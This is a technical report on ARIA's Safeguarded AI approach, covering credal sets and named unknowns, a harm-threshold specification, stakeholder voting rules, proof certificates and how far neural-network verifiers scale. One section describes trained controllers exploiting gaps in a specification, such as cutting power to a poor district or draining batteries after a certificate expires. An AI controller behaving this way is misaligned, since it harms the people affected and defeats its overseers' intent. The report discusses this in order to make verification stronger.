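The usual way to represent both is to replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates this with the Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. The probability of green can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of blue is 2/3 minus that of green.

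Suppose a bet on red has a known 1/3 chance of winning, while green and blue share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown split. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on either of the other colours. No single probability distribution justifies this preference, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3 while adding up to 2/3. But it makes sense for someone who judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for green or blue.

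Such a set is called a credal set. It is convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them, and it includes its boundary. Every event therefore has a lowest and a highest probability across the set. An ordinary distribution is a credal set with one member, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance.

A gatekeeper has to check the highest possible probability of harm. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a robot that crosses a road in two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot gets across with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81, and is stranded in the middle with a probability of up to 0.48. If a specification allowed a probability of at most 0.4 for being stranded, the robot would fail the check, even though that probability is only 0.375 when each move succeeds with the midpoint probability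 of 0.75.

### Before or after the toss

Credal sets work well for one model at a time, but difficulties arise when modellers combine several models, even in an example as simple as a fair coin.

Suppose that something unknown picks heads or tails, and then somebody tosses the coin. If the unknown thing picks heads with probability q, the probability that the pick matches the coin is

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12$$

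The q cancels, so the match has probability exactly 1/2 however little we know about the pick. Now suppose we change only the order, so that the toss comes first. The pick may then depend on how the coin landed. It could match the coin always, never, or some of the time, so the probability of a match can be any number from 0 to 1.

An unknown can come before or after the random draw, depending on when it is settled. The true value of k is a fact about the plant, fixed before tonight's demand is drawn, so it comes first. An attacker's choice comes after the draw if the attacker watches the demand before striking.

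Category theorists describe a kind of uncertainty with a structure called a monad. *Uncertainty in all its flavours*, an online essay, explains monads using elections. Suppose you know what each of several forecasters believes about an election, and you have a belief about which forecaster's view you should adopt. A monad includes a rule for combining these two levels of uncertainty into a single belief about the election. A commutative monad also determines how to combine beliefs about two unrelated elections into a belief about the pair, and the order of the elections doesn't affect the result.

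Probability distributions and plain sets of possibilities both form commutative monads, but the standard monad for credal sets, the "convex powerset of distributions", is not commutative. Its collapsing rule lets every later unknown depend on every earlier outcome, which is why the coin and the pick give different answers depending on which comes first.

This is a serious problem for a programme that builds models from wiring diagrams. When a modeller places the coolant and the equipment side by side, the diagram doesn't show which updates first, and it shouldn't have to. But if one has random noise and the other an unknown disturbance, the diagram's meaning depends on that order. Two teams could draw the same plant, follow the same rules, and get different bounds on the probability of harm.

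A modeller can always assume that the unknowns come last and still get a valid bound, because the credal set for the later pick contains the one for the earlier pick. But the bound may be too loose to be useful. If the harmful event were a match between the pick and the coin, this modeller would report a worst-case probability of 1 when the true probability might be exactly 1/2. In a model with hundreds of unknowns, bounds this loose could easily make every controller fail the check.

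### Giving the unknowns names

Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, called the missing commutativity "very inconvenient" and suggested that variable names might restore it. Sam Staton, an Oxford computer scientist funded by the theory track for his work on categorical probability, spoke about the problem at the next workshop, in March 2024. That spring, Liell-Cock and Staton published a full solution for models with finitely many outcomes in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024).

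They first show that no approach can work without names. In one of their programs, somebody draws a single ball from an urn with an unknown mix of balls marked "true" and "false", and tosses a fair coin. The result is red if the ball is marked "true". Otherwise, it is green on heads and blue on tails. If q is the unknown probability of "true", green and blue each have probability (1 − q)/2, so they are always equally likely. Another program is the same except that it uses one urn for heads and a separate urn for tails, so green and blue can differ in probability. For example, if the heads urn always gives "true" and the tails urn never does, green is impossible and blue has probability 1/2.

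The programs clearly mean different things. But Liell-Cock and Staton want two ordinary laws of reasoning to hold. One law lets people swap steps that don't depend on each other, and add or delete a step whose result goes unused. The other lets them move a step that occurs in both branches of an "if" to just before it, or back again. The laws turn the one-urn program into the two-urn program:

1. Swap the draw and the toss, so that the toss comes first.
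2. Move the draw into both the heads branch and the tails branch.
3. In the tails branch, call the result y instead of x.
4. Add an unused draw to each branch, so that both branches draw an x and a y.
5. Move both draws back out of the branches, then swap them with the toss.

The program now draws from two urns. Each step was valid, so a language that obeys both laws must treat the two programs as equal, even though their credal sets differ.

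The renaming in step 3 causes the problem. Once each branch has its own draw, nothing in the text records whether the two draws come from the same urn. Liell-Cock and Staton therefore give every Knightian choice a name, and two draws share an unknown if and only if they have the same name. Renaming the variable then no longer changes the urn, so the derivation stops at step 3.

Formally, let A be the set of names in a program and 2ᴬ the set of ways to assign "true" or "false" to each name. With D(X) for the probability distributions on the outcomes X, the program is a function

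$$2^A \to D(X)$$

Once all the named unknowns have fixed settings, only ordinary probability is left, for which the order doesn't matter. The credal set consists of every weighted average of the distributions that the different settings produce.

The coin example now has two distinct versions. With one name, there are two settings, both with a match probability of 1/2. A pick that can react to the coin needs one name for heads and another for tails. That gives four settings, with match probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, whose averages cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The modeller has to decide whether the unknown can react to the coin, and anyone can see that decision in the text.

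The result is a graded monad, in which every program carries a list (its "grade") of the names it uses. When modellers join two programs, the names must not overlap, so the second copy of a repeated component gets fresh names unless the modellers mean the copies to share an unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs this way never gives a wider credal set than the older monad does, and sometimes gives a narrower one. They also prove that adding any further equations between programs would either equate different credal sets or break composition.

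The March 2024 workshop had left open how to implement names and whether they would help in practice. Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper answers the first question with a working language embedded in Haskell, an existing programming language. The compiler rejects a program that reuses a name along one path. The rest of the implementation adapts an existing method for coin-flip programs by adding Knightian coins, whose weight is left free between 0 and 1 rather than fixed. With n unknowns there are 2ⁿ extreme settings to check, which soon becomes impractical, so the language also includes a gradient search for the worst case and interval arithmetic, which computes a range guaranteed to contain the true one but possibly wider. Interval arithmetic looks like the better basis for a safety proof, because a search can stop before it reaches the worst case.

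Whether any of this helps with a real plant is still open. The language deals in finite choices, whereas coolant temperatures are continuous.

### The link to infra-Bayesianism

The AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had separately developed similar mathematics in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the whole world exactly. The agent holds something like a credal set and picks the action with the best worst-case expectation. Dalrymple noticed that one of Kosoy and Appel's constructions, the "homogeneous ultracontribution", is almost the same as a monad that programming-language theorists had found independently. Both use convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, where the missing part is the chance that a process never finishes. He asked the theory track to unify them,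 and ARIA funds a project that Kosoy leads.

The two traditions aren't identical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that the basic element in infra-Bayesianism is a measure together with an offset, a fixed amount added to the expected value. An agent can use the offset to track what it stood to gain in situations it has since ruled out. A gatekeeper that only needs to bound a probability of harm can probably do without the offset, which is more useful to an agent that learns as it goes and has to keep its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

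### The harm formula

With the uncertainty written down, somebody still has to define "safe". The first version of Dalrymple's thesis, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), gives this example of a specification:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v\big(\text{AIController},\omega\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v\big(\text{DoNothing},\omega\big)\Big] < 10^{-4}$$

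The notation here is slightly shorter than in the original. The symbol ω stands for one complete outcome of everything the controller doesn't decide, such as the weather, faults, and where people are standing. The world model runs twice on the same ω, once with the AI controller in charge and once with a controller that does nothing. That ω counts against the AI controller if at least one person, v, is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The formula requires this to happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

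As written, the formula has a single distribution over ω. In a model with Knightian unknowns, the bound would have to hold for every distribution in the credal set.

Suppose a world model has 100,000 equally likely runs, so a controller passes if fewer than 10 of them count against it. If the controller does nothing, one person comes to harm in each of 20 runs. The table compares this baseline with two controllers, each of which harms at most one person per run.

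| Controller | People harmed | Harmed, but safe had it done nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20 | 0 | Passes |
| Prevents all 20 harms, but harms 12 different people | 12 | 12 | Fails |
| Harms the same 20 people and 5 more | 25 | 5 | Passes |

The controller that cuts total harm by 40% fails and the one that raises it by a quarter passes because the formula measures harm that the controller adds. This reflects a respectable moral idea, that a machine shouldn't injure one person to spare another, even if that would reduce total harm. But a transport authority choosing between two signalling systems would normally prefer the one with 12 casualties, and this specification would force it to choose the one with 25.

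The formula also counts runs rather than people, so a run in which the controller harms a thousand people weighs the same as a run in which it harms one. The controller with the 5 extra harms would still pass if it harmed a thousand people in each of those 5 runs.

Dalrymple offers the formula only as an example, and his later revision of the thesis points to alternatives. He cites work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm, which would allow degrees of harm as well as a yes or no. He also cites a decision rule by Halpern and Samantha Leung based on regret, the gap between what an action achieved and the best that any available action could have achieved. A regret-based specification would penalise a controller for each of the 20 people it could have saved and didn't. But it would require people to agree on a single scale for all the outcomes, which the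 yes-or-no formula avoids.

### What counts as doing nothing

"Do nothing" is less clear on an electricity grid than in the example. It could mean that all generators stay at their last setting, that the present operators and their software carry on as before, or that nobody balances the grid. If nobody balances it, the grid soon blacks out and many people are harmed in the baseline run. The AI controller could then cause the same blackout and pass, because everyone it harmed would have been harmed anyway. The same controller would fail if the baseline were the present operators.

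When a system replaces an existing one, the existing operators seem the fairer baseline. Dalrymple already prefers applications that have a current controller to compare with, although his purpose is to measure performance. But this baseline sets the standard only as high as current practice, so if the current operators injure someone every month, a new controller that causes the same injuries would pass.

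The baseline also raises a deeper problem, because the formula depends on what would have happened to the *same* people under the *same* chance events. Suppose that doing nothing harms one person in each of 20 of the 100,000 runs, and the AI controller also harms one person in each of 20 runs. The controller passes if the same people are harmed in the same runs, because it has added no harm, but it fails if they are different people, because it has added 20 harms. Models of these two cases predict the same injury rate under either policy, and nobody can observe the same day on the grid both with and without the controller, so experiments on the grid may never show which model is right.

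A cautious engineer can avoid the problem by bounding the probability of any harm, not just added harm. If the probability that the controller's run contains any harm is below 1 in 10,000, the probability of added harm is too, whatever the baseline. Such a bound is also easier to certify, for instance with a function of the state whose expected value never rises. However, it also counts accidents the controller couldn't have prevented, so where accidents are common no controller will pass.

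### What a threshold of 1 in 10,000 means

A probability of harm means little until somebody says how long a run lasts and how many there will be. If 10,000 copies of a controller each run once, independently, with a probability of harm of exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one harmful run is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation applies to one controller that operates for 27 years under a certificate that covers one day at a time. To keep the probability for the whole fleet at 1 in 10,000, each run would need a bound of about 1 in 100 million.

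Assuming that runs fail independently can overstate the chance of any harm while understating how much harm could occur at once. If a single storm can defeat every copy, the chance of at least one harm may be far below 63%, but when harm does occur, it involves thousands of sites. The expected number of harmful runs is one in either case. A regulator would want to distinguish between a steady series of separate accidents and a rare catastrophe, but bounding the risk of each run separately doesn't show which to expect.

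Nuclear and aviation engineers deal with this by using F-N curves, which show how often (F) events occur that kill N or more people. The permitted frequency usually falls steeply as N grows. In his October 2024 call for sociotechnical proposals, Dalrymple asked for ways to elicit such curves from the public and adapt them to AI. Such curves would be a clear improvement on a single number, because a controller would have to meet a separate bound for each scale of accident.

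### Who chooses

A checker can verify that a probability is below 1 in 10,000, but not whether that level is acceptable. Dalrymple recognised in the first thesis that a method for making AI meet arbitrary specifications is risky if the people affected have no say in those specifications. He planned a "sociotechnical gate" at which stakeholder groups would deliberate about acceptable risk and make the final decision on each deployment. The October 2024 funding call offered £3.4m for this work, about 6% of the programme's budget, for projects of up to 18 months.

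Of the six teams ARIA picked, two work most directly on the content of specifications. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on how groups can deliberate about specifications, and the computer scientist Markus Brill leads one on how to combine conflicting preferences. The other four teams cover law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify a system's safety while preserving privacy.

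*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), which the call cites, warns that naive methods of combining preferences can produce cyclical preferences or logically inconsistent conclusions. For example, three groups might be writing a specification for a grid that, in a shortage, can protect both the north and the south only by buying emergency power. The first group wants to protect both regions and buy the power, the second wants to protect only the north and buy nothing, and the third wants to protect only the south and buy nothing. Each position is consistent, but if the groups vote clause by clause, majorities will support protecting the north, protecting the south, and not buying power. No controller can satisfy all three clauses in a shortage. The proof search would at least fail and reveal this problem, whereas a foolish but consistent specification would pass.

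Majorities can also be unfair. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a case study in which a popular way of eliciting and aggregating preferences, on questions such as whom a self-driving car should protect, could lead to a tyranny of the majority. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill, try to prevent this in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* by having each voter rate every option and mark which ones are acceptable. Society may then consent to all, some or none of the options. One of their examples is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval.

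They give three reasons to withhold consent: too few people accept the option, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple approval threshold deals with the lack of support. To protect minorities they define a veto. A group S out of n voters blocks an option c if everyone in the group finds c unacceptable and

$$\mu\big(B_S(c)\big) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}$$

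where μ(B_S(c)) is the share of all options that every member of the group strictly prefers to c. Suppose 100 residents are considering 10 possible specifications, and 25 of them live beside a substation. They need to agree that more than 75% of the options are better than c. If the same two options are at the bottom of all 25 lists, and all 25 people find both unacceptable, they can block both, even if the other 75 residents like them. They can't block a third. Whenever the rule excludes an option, anyone can see which group was responsible.

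Dong and colleagues prefer a variant in which a minority's blocking power also depends on how many people accept the option. They tested their rules on five datasets from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas, and found that rules that violate one of the principles in theory also violate it on real data. This work does not show that people can rank formal safety specifications. Few of us have a settled preference between 1 chance in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and a voting rule can only combine opinions people already have. This is a good reason to fund deliberation as well as voting theory.

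Still, the present alternative is worse. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule, with the people it affects as voters and its possible outputs as candidates. A rule that always follows one voter is a dictatorship. Many current AI systems take no input from any voter, which the paper describes as possibly more extreme than a dictatorship.

### When the specification misses the point

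Even a specification that everybody approved can fail to capture what they wanted. "Harmed" has to be turned into a precise condition on the states of the world model, which usually means leaving things out. Dalrymple's example in his later revision is "Injured", which is easier to define than "Harmed" but narrower. Suppose a grid controller has to keep costs down without injuring anyone. It might learn to cut off power every evening to one poor district that has no hospital. The proof would be valid because nobody is injured, but the residents would be furious.

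Training makes such results more likely than bad luck alone would. It rewards performance, so a controller can learn to improve its performance by sacrificing whatever the specification leaves out, or by taking as much risk as the specification permits. If slightly more danger saves slightly more money, a well-trained controller will tend to end up close to the 1 in 10,000 limit, even if the designers hoped it would be safer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open problems, warns that a specification that suits the training and test inputs may reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists scalable methods for finding such loopholes as a research area.

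A commenter on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, made a related objection to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. Most ways to meet a specification of fewer than one catastrophe per thousand years might still be highly undesirable, because the specification doesn't include everything people care about. One proposed remedy is to penalise a system for enforcing any additional facts about the world. The commenter called this penalty a "two-edged sword" because people want many additional facts to stay true, such as that the trains keep running.

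The same commenter asked what happens after the guarantee expires. Dalrymple's revised plan for training controllers aimed at guarantees over a finite period, which are far easier to prove. But a controller with a one-week certificate could leave every battery on the grid empty at midnight on the last day. Designers can add a condition on the final state, but they have to foresee the problem.

Longer specifications close some of these gaps, but they are harder to read and prove. Ammann's 2026 thesis therefore puts much of the effort into tools that help people work out and express what they want (elicitation) and tools that show them edge cases and counterexamples before they approve anything. The two controllers from the table would make a good test. People might well approve the formula after reading it, then object when they saw that it rejects the controller that harms 12 people and accepts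 the one that harms 25.

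## Finding and checking a proof about a learned controller

Once people have approved a world model and a specification, the next step is to prove that a particular controller meets the specification. Dalrymple leaves the search for a proof to untrusted AI, because the checker will reject any false certificate. If the system's state is a single number, the whole check can be written in a few lines.

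### A certificate for a fault count

Suppose a controller manages a machine that develops minor faults. At each step, the number of faults rises by one with probability 0.2 and falls by one with probability 0.8. The episode ends if the count reaches 0, and a count of 10 is unsafe. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 10.

The proof search proposes this function of the fault count n:

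$$V(n) = 4^{\,n-10}$$

V equals 1 at 10 faults, and each fault fewer divides it by four. Its expected value after one step is

$$0.2\cdot 4V(n) + 0.8\cdot \tfrac14 V(n) = V(n)$$

so on average V neither rises nor falls. Now follow the process until the count reaches 0 or 10. The average of V at that point, over all the ways the episode can go, still equals V at the start. Every episode that ends at 10 contributes a value of 1 to this average, and no episode contributes less than zero. The share of episodes that end at 10 therefore can't exceed the starting value of V.

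Starting from 3 faults, that value is 4⁻⁷, or about 0.00006, which meets the bound of 0.0001. Starting from 4, it is 4⁻⁶, or about 0.00024, so this certificate fails to establish the bound. No other certificate could establish it from 4 either, because this model is simple enough to have an exact formula for the probability, which also gives about 0.00024. Most real systems have no known exact formula, so a failed certificate could mean either that the controller is unsafe or that the search picked the wrong function.

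The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 at a count of 10, that its expected value doesn't rise from any count between 1 and 9, and that its starting value is at most 0.0001. An untrustworthy search might propose 5ⁿ⁻¹⁰, which seems to give a better bound, but the checker would reject it because its expected value rises by 16% in one step.

Nobody knows a fault rate exactly, so let the upward probability be p. The expected value after one step becomes

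$$p\cdot 4V(n) + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac14 V(n) = (0.25 + 3.75p)\,V(n)$$

This is at most V(n) whenever the upward probability p is at most 0.2, so the same V works for all such p. It also works if p changes within that limit from step to step in response to what has happened so far, as an attacker's choices might, because the inequality holds at each step separately. If p could be as high as 0.21, this V would fail, but a search could then try (79/21)ⁿ⁻¹⁰, which works for p up to 0.21 and bounds the probability from 3 faults at about 0.00009.

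### What each kind of certificate can show

V is a supermartingale certificate, which suits specifications that bound a probability. Dalrymple wants the proof language to accept many other kinds of certificate, so that an AI system can use whichever valid argument it finds.

| Kind of evidence | What the checker confirms | What this shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | A function is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and no step takes it from negative to positive | The system never reaches an unsafe state | The conditions must hold at every state, and no barrier exists if rare bad luck can cause harm |
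| Lyapunov function | A function is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step | The system settles at the target | It doesn't rule out harm on the way without a further argument |
| Supermartingale certificate | A function's expected value never rises | The probability of reaching an unsafe state is below some number | The checker needs a bound on an average at every state |
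| Bound propagation | The ranges at each layer of a network follow from the ranges at the layer before | The network's output stays within limits for a whole box of inputs | The ranges are often too wide, so the tool has to split the box |
| Solver proof | Each step in a list of logical and arithmetical steps is valid | Any statement that the solver's language can express | The number of cases can double with every neuron |

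People often combine these methods. The functions in the first three rows support claims about a system over time, while bound propagation or a solver can show that such a function meets its conditions everywhere. Dalrymple suggests using logical arguments to divide an unbounded state space into finitely many bounded pieces, then finding a numerical certificate for each piece.

The search is easiest when the function and all the equations are polynomials. Each condition can then say that some polynomial is never negative, and writing that polynomial as a sum of squares is enough to prove it. For example, x² − 2x + 1 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)². *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) presents a way to search for certificates of this form by convex optimisation, a well-understood kind of numerical search,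 and the same search can also find a controller. The method works poorly on large systems, so many researchers now train a neural network to be the function V, which is then called a neural certificate.

A solver's result needs more work before a small program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this work for Marabou, a network verifier that is itself too complicated to verify. Marabou divides a question into a tree of cases and shows that each case leads to linear inequalities with no solution. By Farkas's lemma, such inequalities always have a weighted sum that is plainly false. For instance, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 4 can't all hold, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 5. The checker only has to compute these sums and confirm that the tree covers every case.

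Researchers have built a formally verified checker for these proofs. The gatekeeper needs probabilistic guarantees, but in 2025 no comparable checker existed for the newer verifiers that give them, because their proofs depend on probability theory or differential equations that someone must first formalise.

### What a network's type leaves out

In the cooling loop, the controller is a function π that turns the coolant deviation x and the equipment deviation y into an action a. Category theory gives π a type, which specifies that it takes two real numbers and returns one. Dalrymple notes that neural networks are "just continuous functions" in the modelling language, so they fit into it easily. But the type doesn't specify which action π returns for a given x and y.

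Suppose the specification requires the coolant to stay within 1 degree of its target and the equipment within 0.4 degrees. One controller returns −0.5x and another returns 2x, where x is the coolant's deviation from its target. If the coolant is 1 degree too warm and the equipment 0.4 degrees too warm, the first controller brings the coolant to 0.4 degrees above target at the next step, and the second heats it to 2.9 degrees above. Both controllers have the same type and connect to the loop through the same lens, so somebody has to use the network's weights to tell which way a learned controller behaves.

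A network can compute −0.5x with two ReLU neurons. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, and the network is

$$a = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The simplest form of bound propagation uses interval arithmetic. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so a is between −0.5 and 0.5. The next coolant deviation is 0.5x + y + a, so its computed upper bound is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4. The specification allows at most 1, so the proof fails, although the true maximum is 0.4. The bound is too high because the calculation ignores how a depends on x, and so includes the case where the controller heats coolant that is already too warm.

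Splitting the infinitely many states into two cases, by the sign of x, repairs the proof. If x is between 0 and 1, then a is between −0.5 and 0, and the next coolant deviation is between −0.9 and 0.9. The case of negative x is symmetric. The next equipment deviation, 0.2x + 0.5y, is never more than 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in either direction. So if both temperatures are within their limits now, they will be at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

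Better tools track some of the connections that interval arithmetic loses. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the main annual competition for network verifiers, bounds each neuron above and below by a linear function of the inputs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and tries again on each part, a method known as branch and bound. In the cooling loop, such a tool would find that a is exactly −0.5x for positive x, and therefore that the next coolant deviation is y.

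Splitting is why these proofs take so much computation. If a proof needs ten slices along each axis, two state variables give 100 cells and six give a million. A tool can instead split on whether each neuron is on or off, but then 30 neurons can produce about a billion cases.

### How large a controller anyone can verify

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the required property or by finding a counterexample. Both the networks and the questions vary enormously in size.

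| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the question covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped regions around the target state | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Parts of the state space | 186 of 186 |
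| Power flow on a grid (ml4acopf) | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Small changes to one pattern of demand | 68 of 69 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to the pixels of one picture | 18 of 18 |

The 138 million parameters in the last row are weak evidence of how large a controller anyone could certify. For that network, the tool checks whether changes to a particular picture can change its label, so it only has to examine the network's behaviour near that picture. A certificate for a controller has to hold for every state the system might visit. The benchmarks that require something close to this use networks with at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs.

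The power-flow benchmark is the closest to Dalrymple's application. Its networks predict how to run the generators for a given demand, and the tools check that the prediction doesn't break the limits on lines and voltages by more than a tolerance. But each check covers a single decision near one known pattern of demand, so it doesn't cover what happens when the network makes a series of decisions that each change the state of the grid.

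The drone proofs apply to an approximation of the drone's motion. The designers replaced its equations of motion with a small neural network so that the verifiers would only have to handle ReLU neurons. Even with this simplification, only two of the competing tools proved any of the 68 properties in this benchmark that hold.

The problem is harder when a system moves continuously under random disturbances. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train neural certificates for such systems, using a rule that generalises the fault count. They scale the certificate V so that it is at most 1 at every starting state and at least β at every unsafe one. If V is never negative and its expected value falls everywhere in between, the probability that the system reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/β. Starting from 3 faults, the fault-count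 certificate has a β of 4⁷, or 16,384.

To see how the computation grows with the number of state variables, they used a standard random process that they could extend to any number of variables, and required a 95% probability of success.

| State variables | Cells | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | Proof for every state |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | Proof for every state |
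| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | Proof for every state |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | Proof for every state |
| 10 | None | 94 seconds | Statistical guarantee only |

Each extra variable multiplied the time by between 7 and 46. The method is still a clear advance, since the best earlier one, from 2025, ran out of memory at three variables. But Dalrymple's example of a 1 in 10,000 limit needs a β of 10,000, compared with 20 for a 95% guarantee.

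The result for ten variables comes from a method that samples a million states instead of dividing up the space. With very high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a region of about 0.01% of the space, as measured by the sampling. The method guarantees nothing there, and the bound on the probability of failure is valid only if the conditions hold in that region too. A gatekeeper shouldn't accept this result as a proof, because the region could lie on a path the system often takes.

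Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with their certificates. The most realistic example was the XV-15, a NASA aircraft that tilts its rotors to change from hovering to forward flight. With three state variables, the run took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells, again for a 95% guarantee. Every simulated flight succeeded.

Other recent work makes the same kind of proof faster. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents an exact method for checking Lyapunov functions that are networks with few layers, and reports large speedups over earlier tools. The α,β-CROWN team said in 2025 that a new way of discarding parts of the problem could cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. These gains help, but halving the running time doesn't offset even one more state variable if each one multiplies the time by 7 or more. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz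 Neural Networks* (2026), which tests a fast verifier on six systems, acknowledges that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and that proofs can eventually become intractable.

Neural certificates have had more success with computer hardware. In model checking, a program determines whether every possible run of a system satisfies a requirement, such as that every request eventually gets a reply. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) trains a network on random runs of a chip design to serve as a certificate, then uses a solver to check that the certificate is valid for all runs. The method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers on a set of standard designs. This is good evidence that learned certificates can outperform hand-built search methods developed over decades. But the system being checked is an ordinary digital circuit,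 and the only network involved is the certificate, so the result is little evidence about large learned controllers.

Giacobbe also leads a team with £1.17m from ARIA to build software for such certificates. He names the "curse of dimensionality" as the team's biggest challenge on the project's Manifund funding page, *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*.

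### Training a controller that a verifier can handle

Developers can make a learned controller easier to verify by choosing its network with verification in mind. If they consider verification only after training, it is likely to fail. When Kong and colleagues applied their certificates straight after ordinary training, at least one sampled state violated the conditions in every case study.

A common remedy is counterexample-guided training, which *VeRecycle* (2025) describes as the state of the art for certificates of this type:

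1. Developers train a network on a sample of states. It can be the controller, the certificate or both.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, the developers add that state to the training data and train again.
4. If it proves that there is no such state, training stops, and the result comes with a proof.

Suppose the cooling controller returned 2x during its first round of training. The verifier might report the state in which the coolant is 1 degree too warm and the equipment 0.4 degrees too warm. Training on that state would lower the controller's output there, and the verifier would then look for other failures. Red-teaming also feeds failures back to developers, but it ends when the red-teamers run out of time or ideas, whereas this training loop succeeds only when the verifier has covered every state.

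*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a general version in which people supply a proof rule, such as the one about β, and the loop finds a network that satisfies it. Ammann wants the programme's software to store counterexamples to failed certificates next to the world model, so that AI agents can use them in the next round of search.

The loop may never finish, because correcting one state can break another. Kong and colleagues point out that some solvers also report false counterexamples because they work only to within a tolerance. Their method avoids the loop by putting the verifier's calculation inside training. It computes a bound on the worst violation in each cell, and training pushes the sum of these bounds towards zero. If the sum reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state and no separate check is needed. When they train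 a controller this way, it learns to do its task in a way that can be verified.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less capable. The 2026 competition included image classifiers trained for provable robustness. One labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, compared with well over 90% for ordinary networks. α,β-CROWN could prove that small changes wouldn't alter the correct label for 66.0% of the images, and ran out of time on 6.6%. A wider network of the same design got 85.4% right, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the timeouts rose to 14.3%. The extra timeouts alone could account for the drop, so the wider network may well be just as robust, but a gatekeeper would still have to reject the cases without a proof.

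This is a problem for Dalrymple's workflow, in which the controller starts as a copy of a frontier model. Developers would have to make it many millions of times smaller to match the size of the drone network in the competition. It is not yet known whether a network that small could still run a grid better than existing software.

### What AI provers change

By late 2026, AI systems could prove research-level theorems and write out the proofs in languages such as Lean, whose small core program checks every step. Ammann's plan to leave the search to AI and keep the checker small therefore looks much more practical than it did in 2024. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports an earlier measurement in which AI succeeded at writing verified code 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver. The speaker expected these rates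 to improve very soon.

Much of the work behind a certificate is ordinary mathematics and programming, which AI can make much less laborious. It can prove the general rule about β once, for use with every later system. It can formalise the probability theory that checkers for probabilistic certificates still need. For a system like the fault count, it can guess the form of V, then try other versions until one works.

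AI can also write the verification tools. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck was the runner-up in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on a long series of research papers. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378, although it entered only about half as many benchmarks.

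But Vibecheck achieved this mostly with known methods, such as bound propagation and branch and bound, so it faces the same growth in the number of cases. On the hard image classifiers, it settled 33 of 60 questions, while α,β-CROWN settled 38. The drone benchmark used the same network in 2025 and 2026, with 275 parameters and six inputs.

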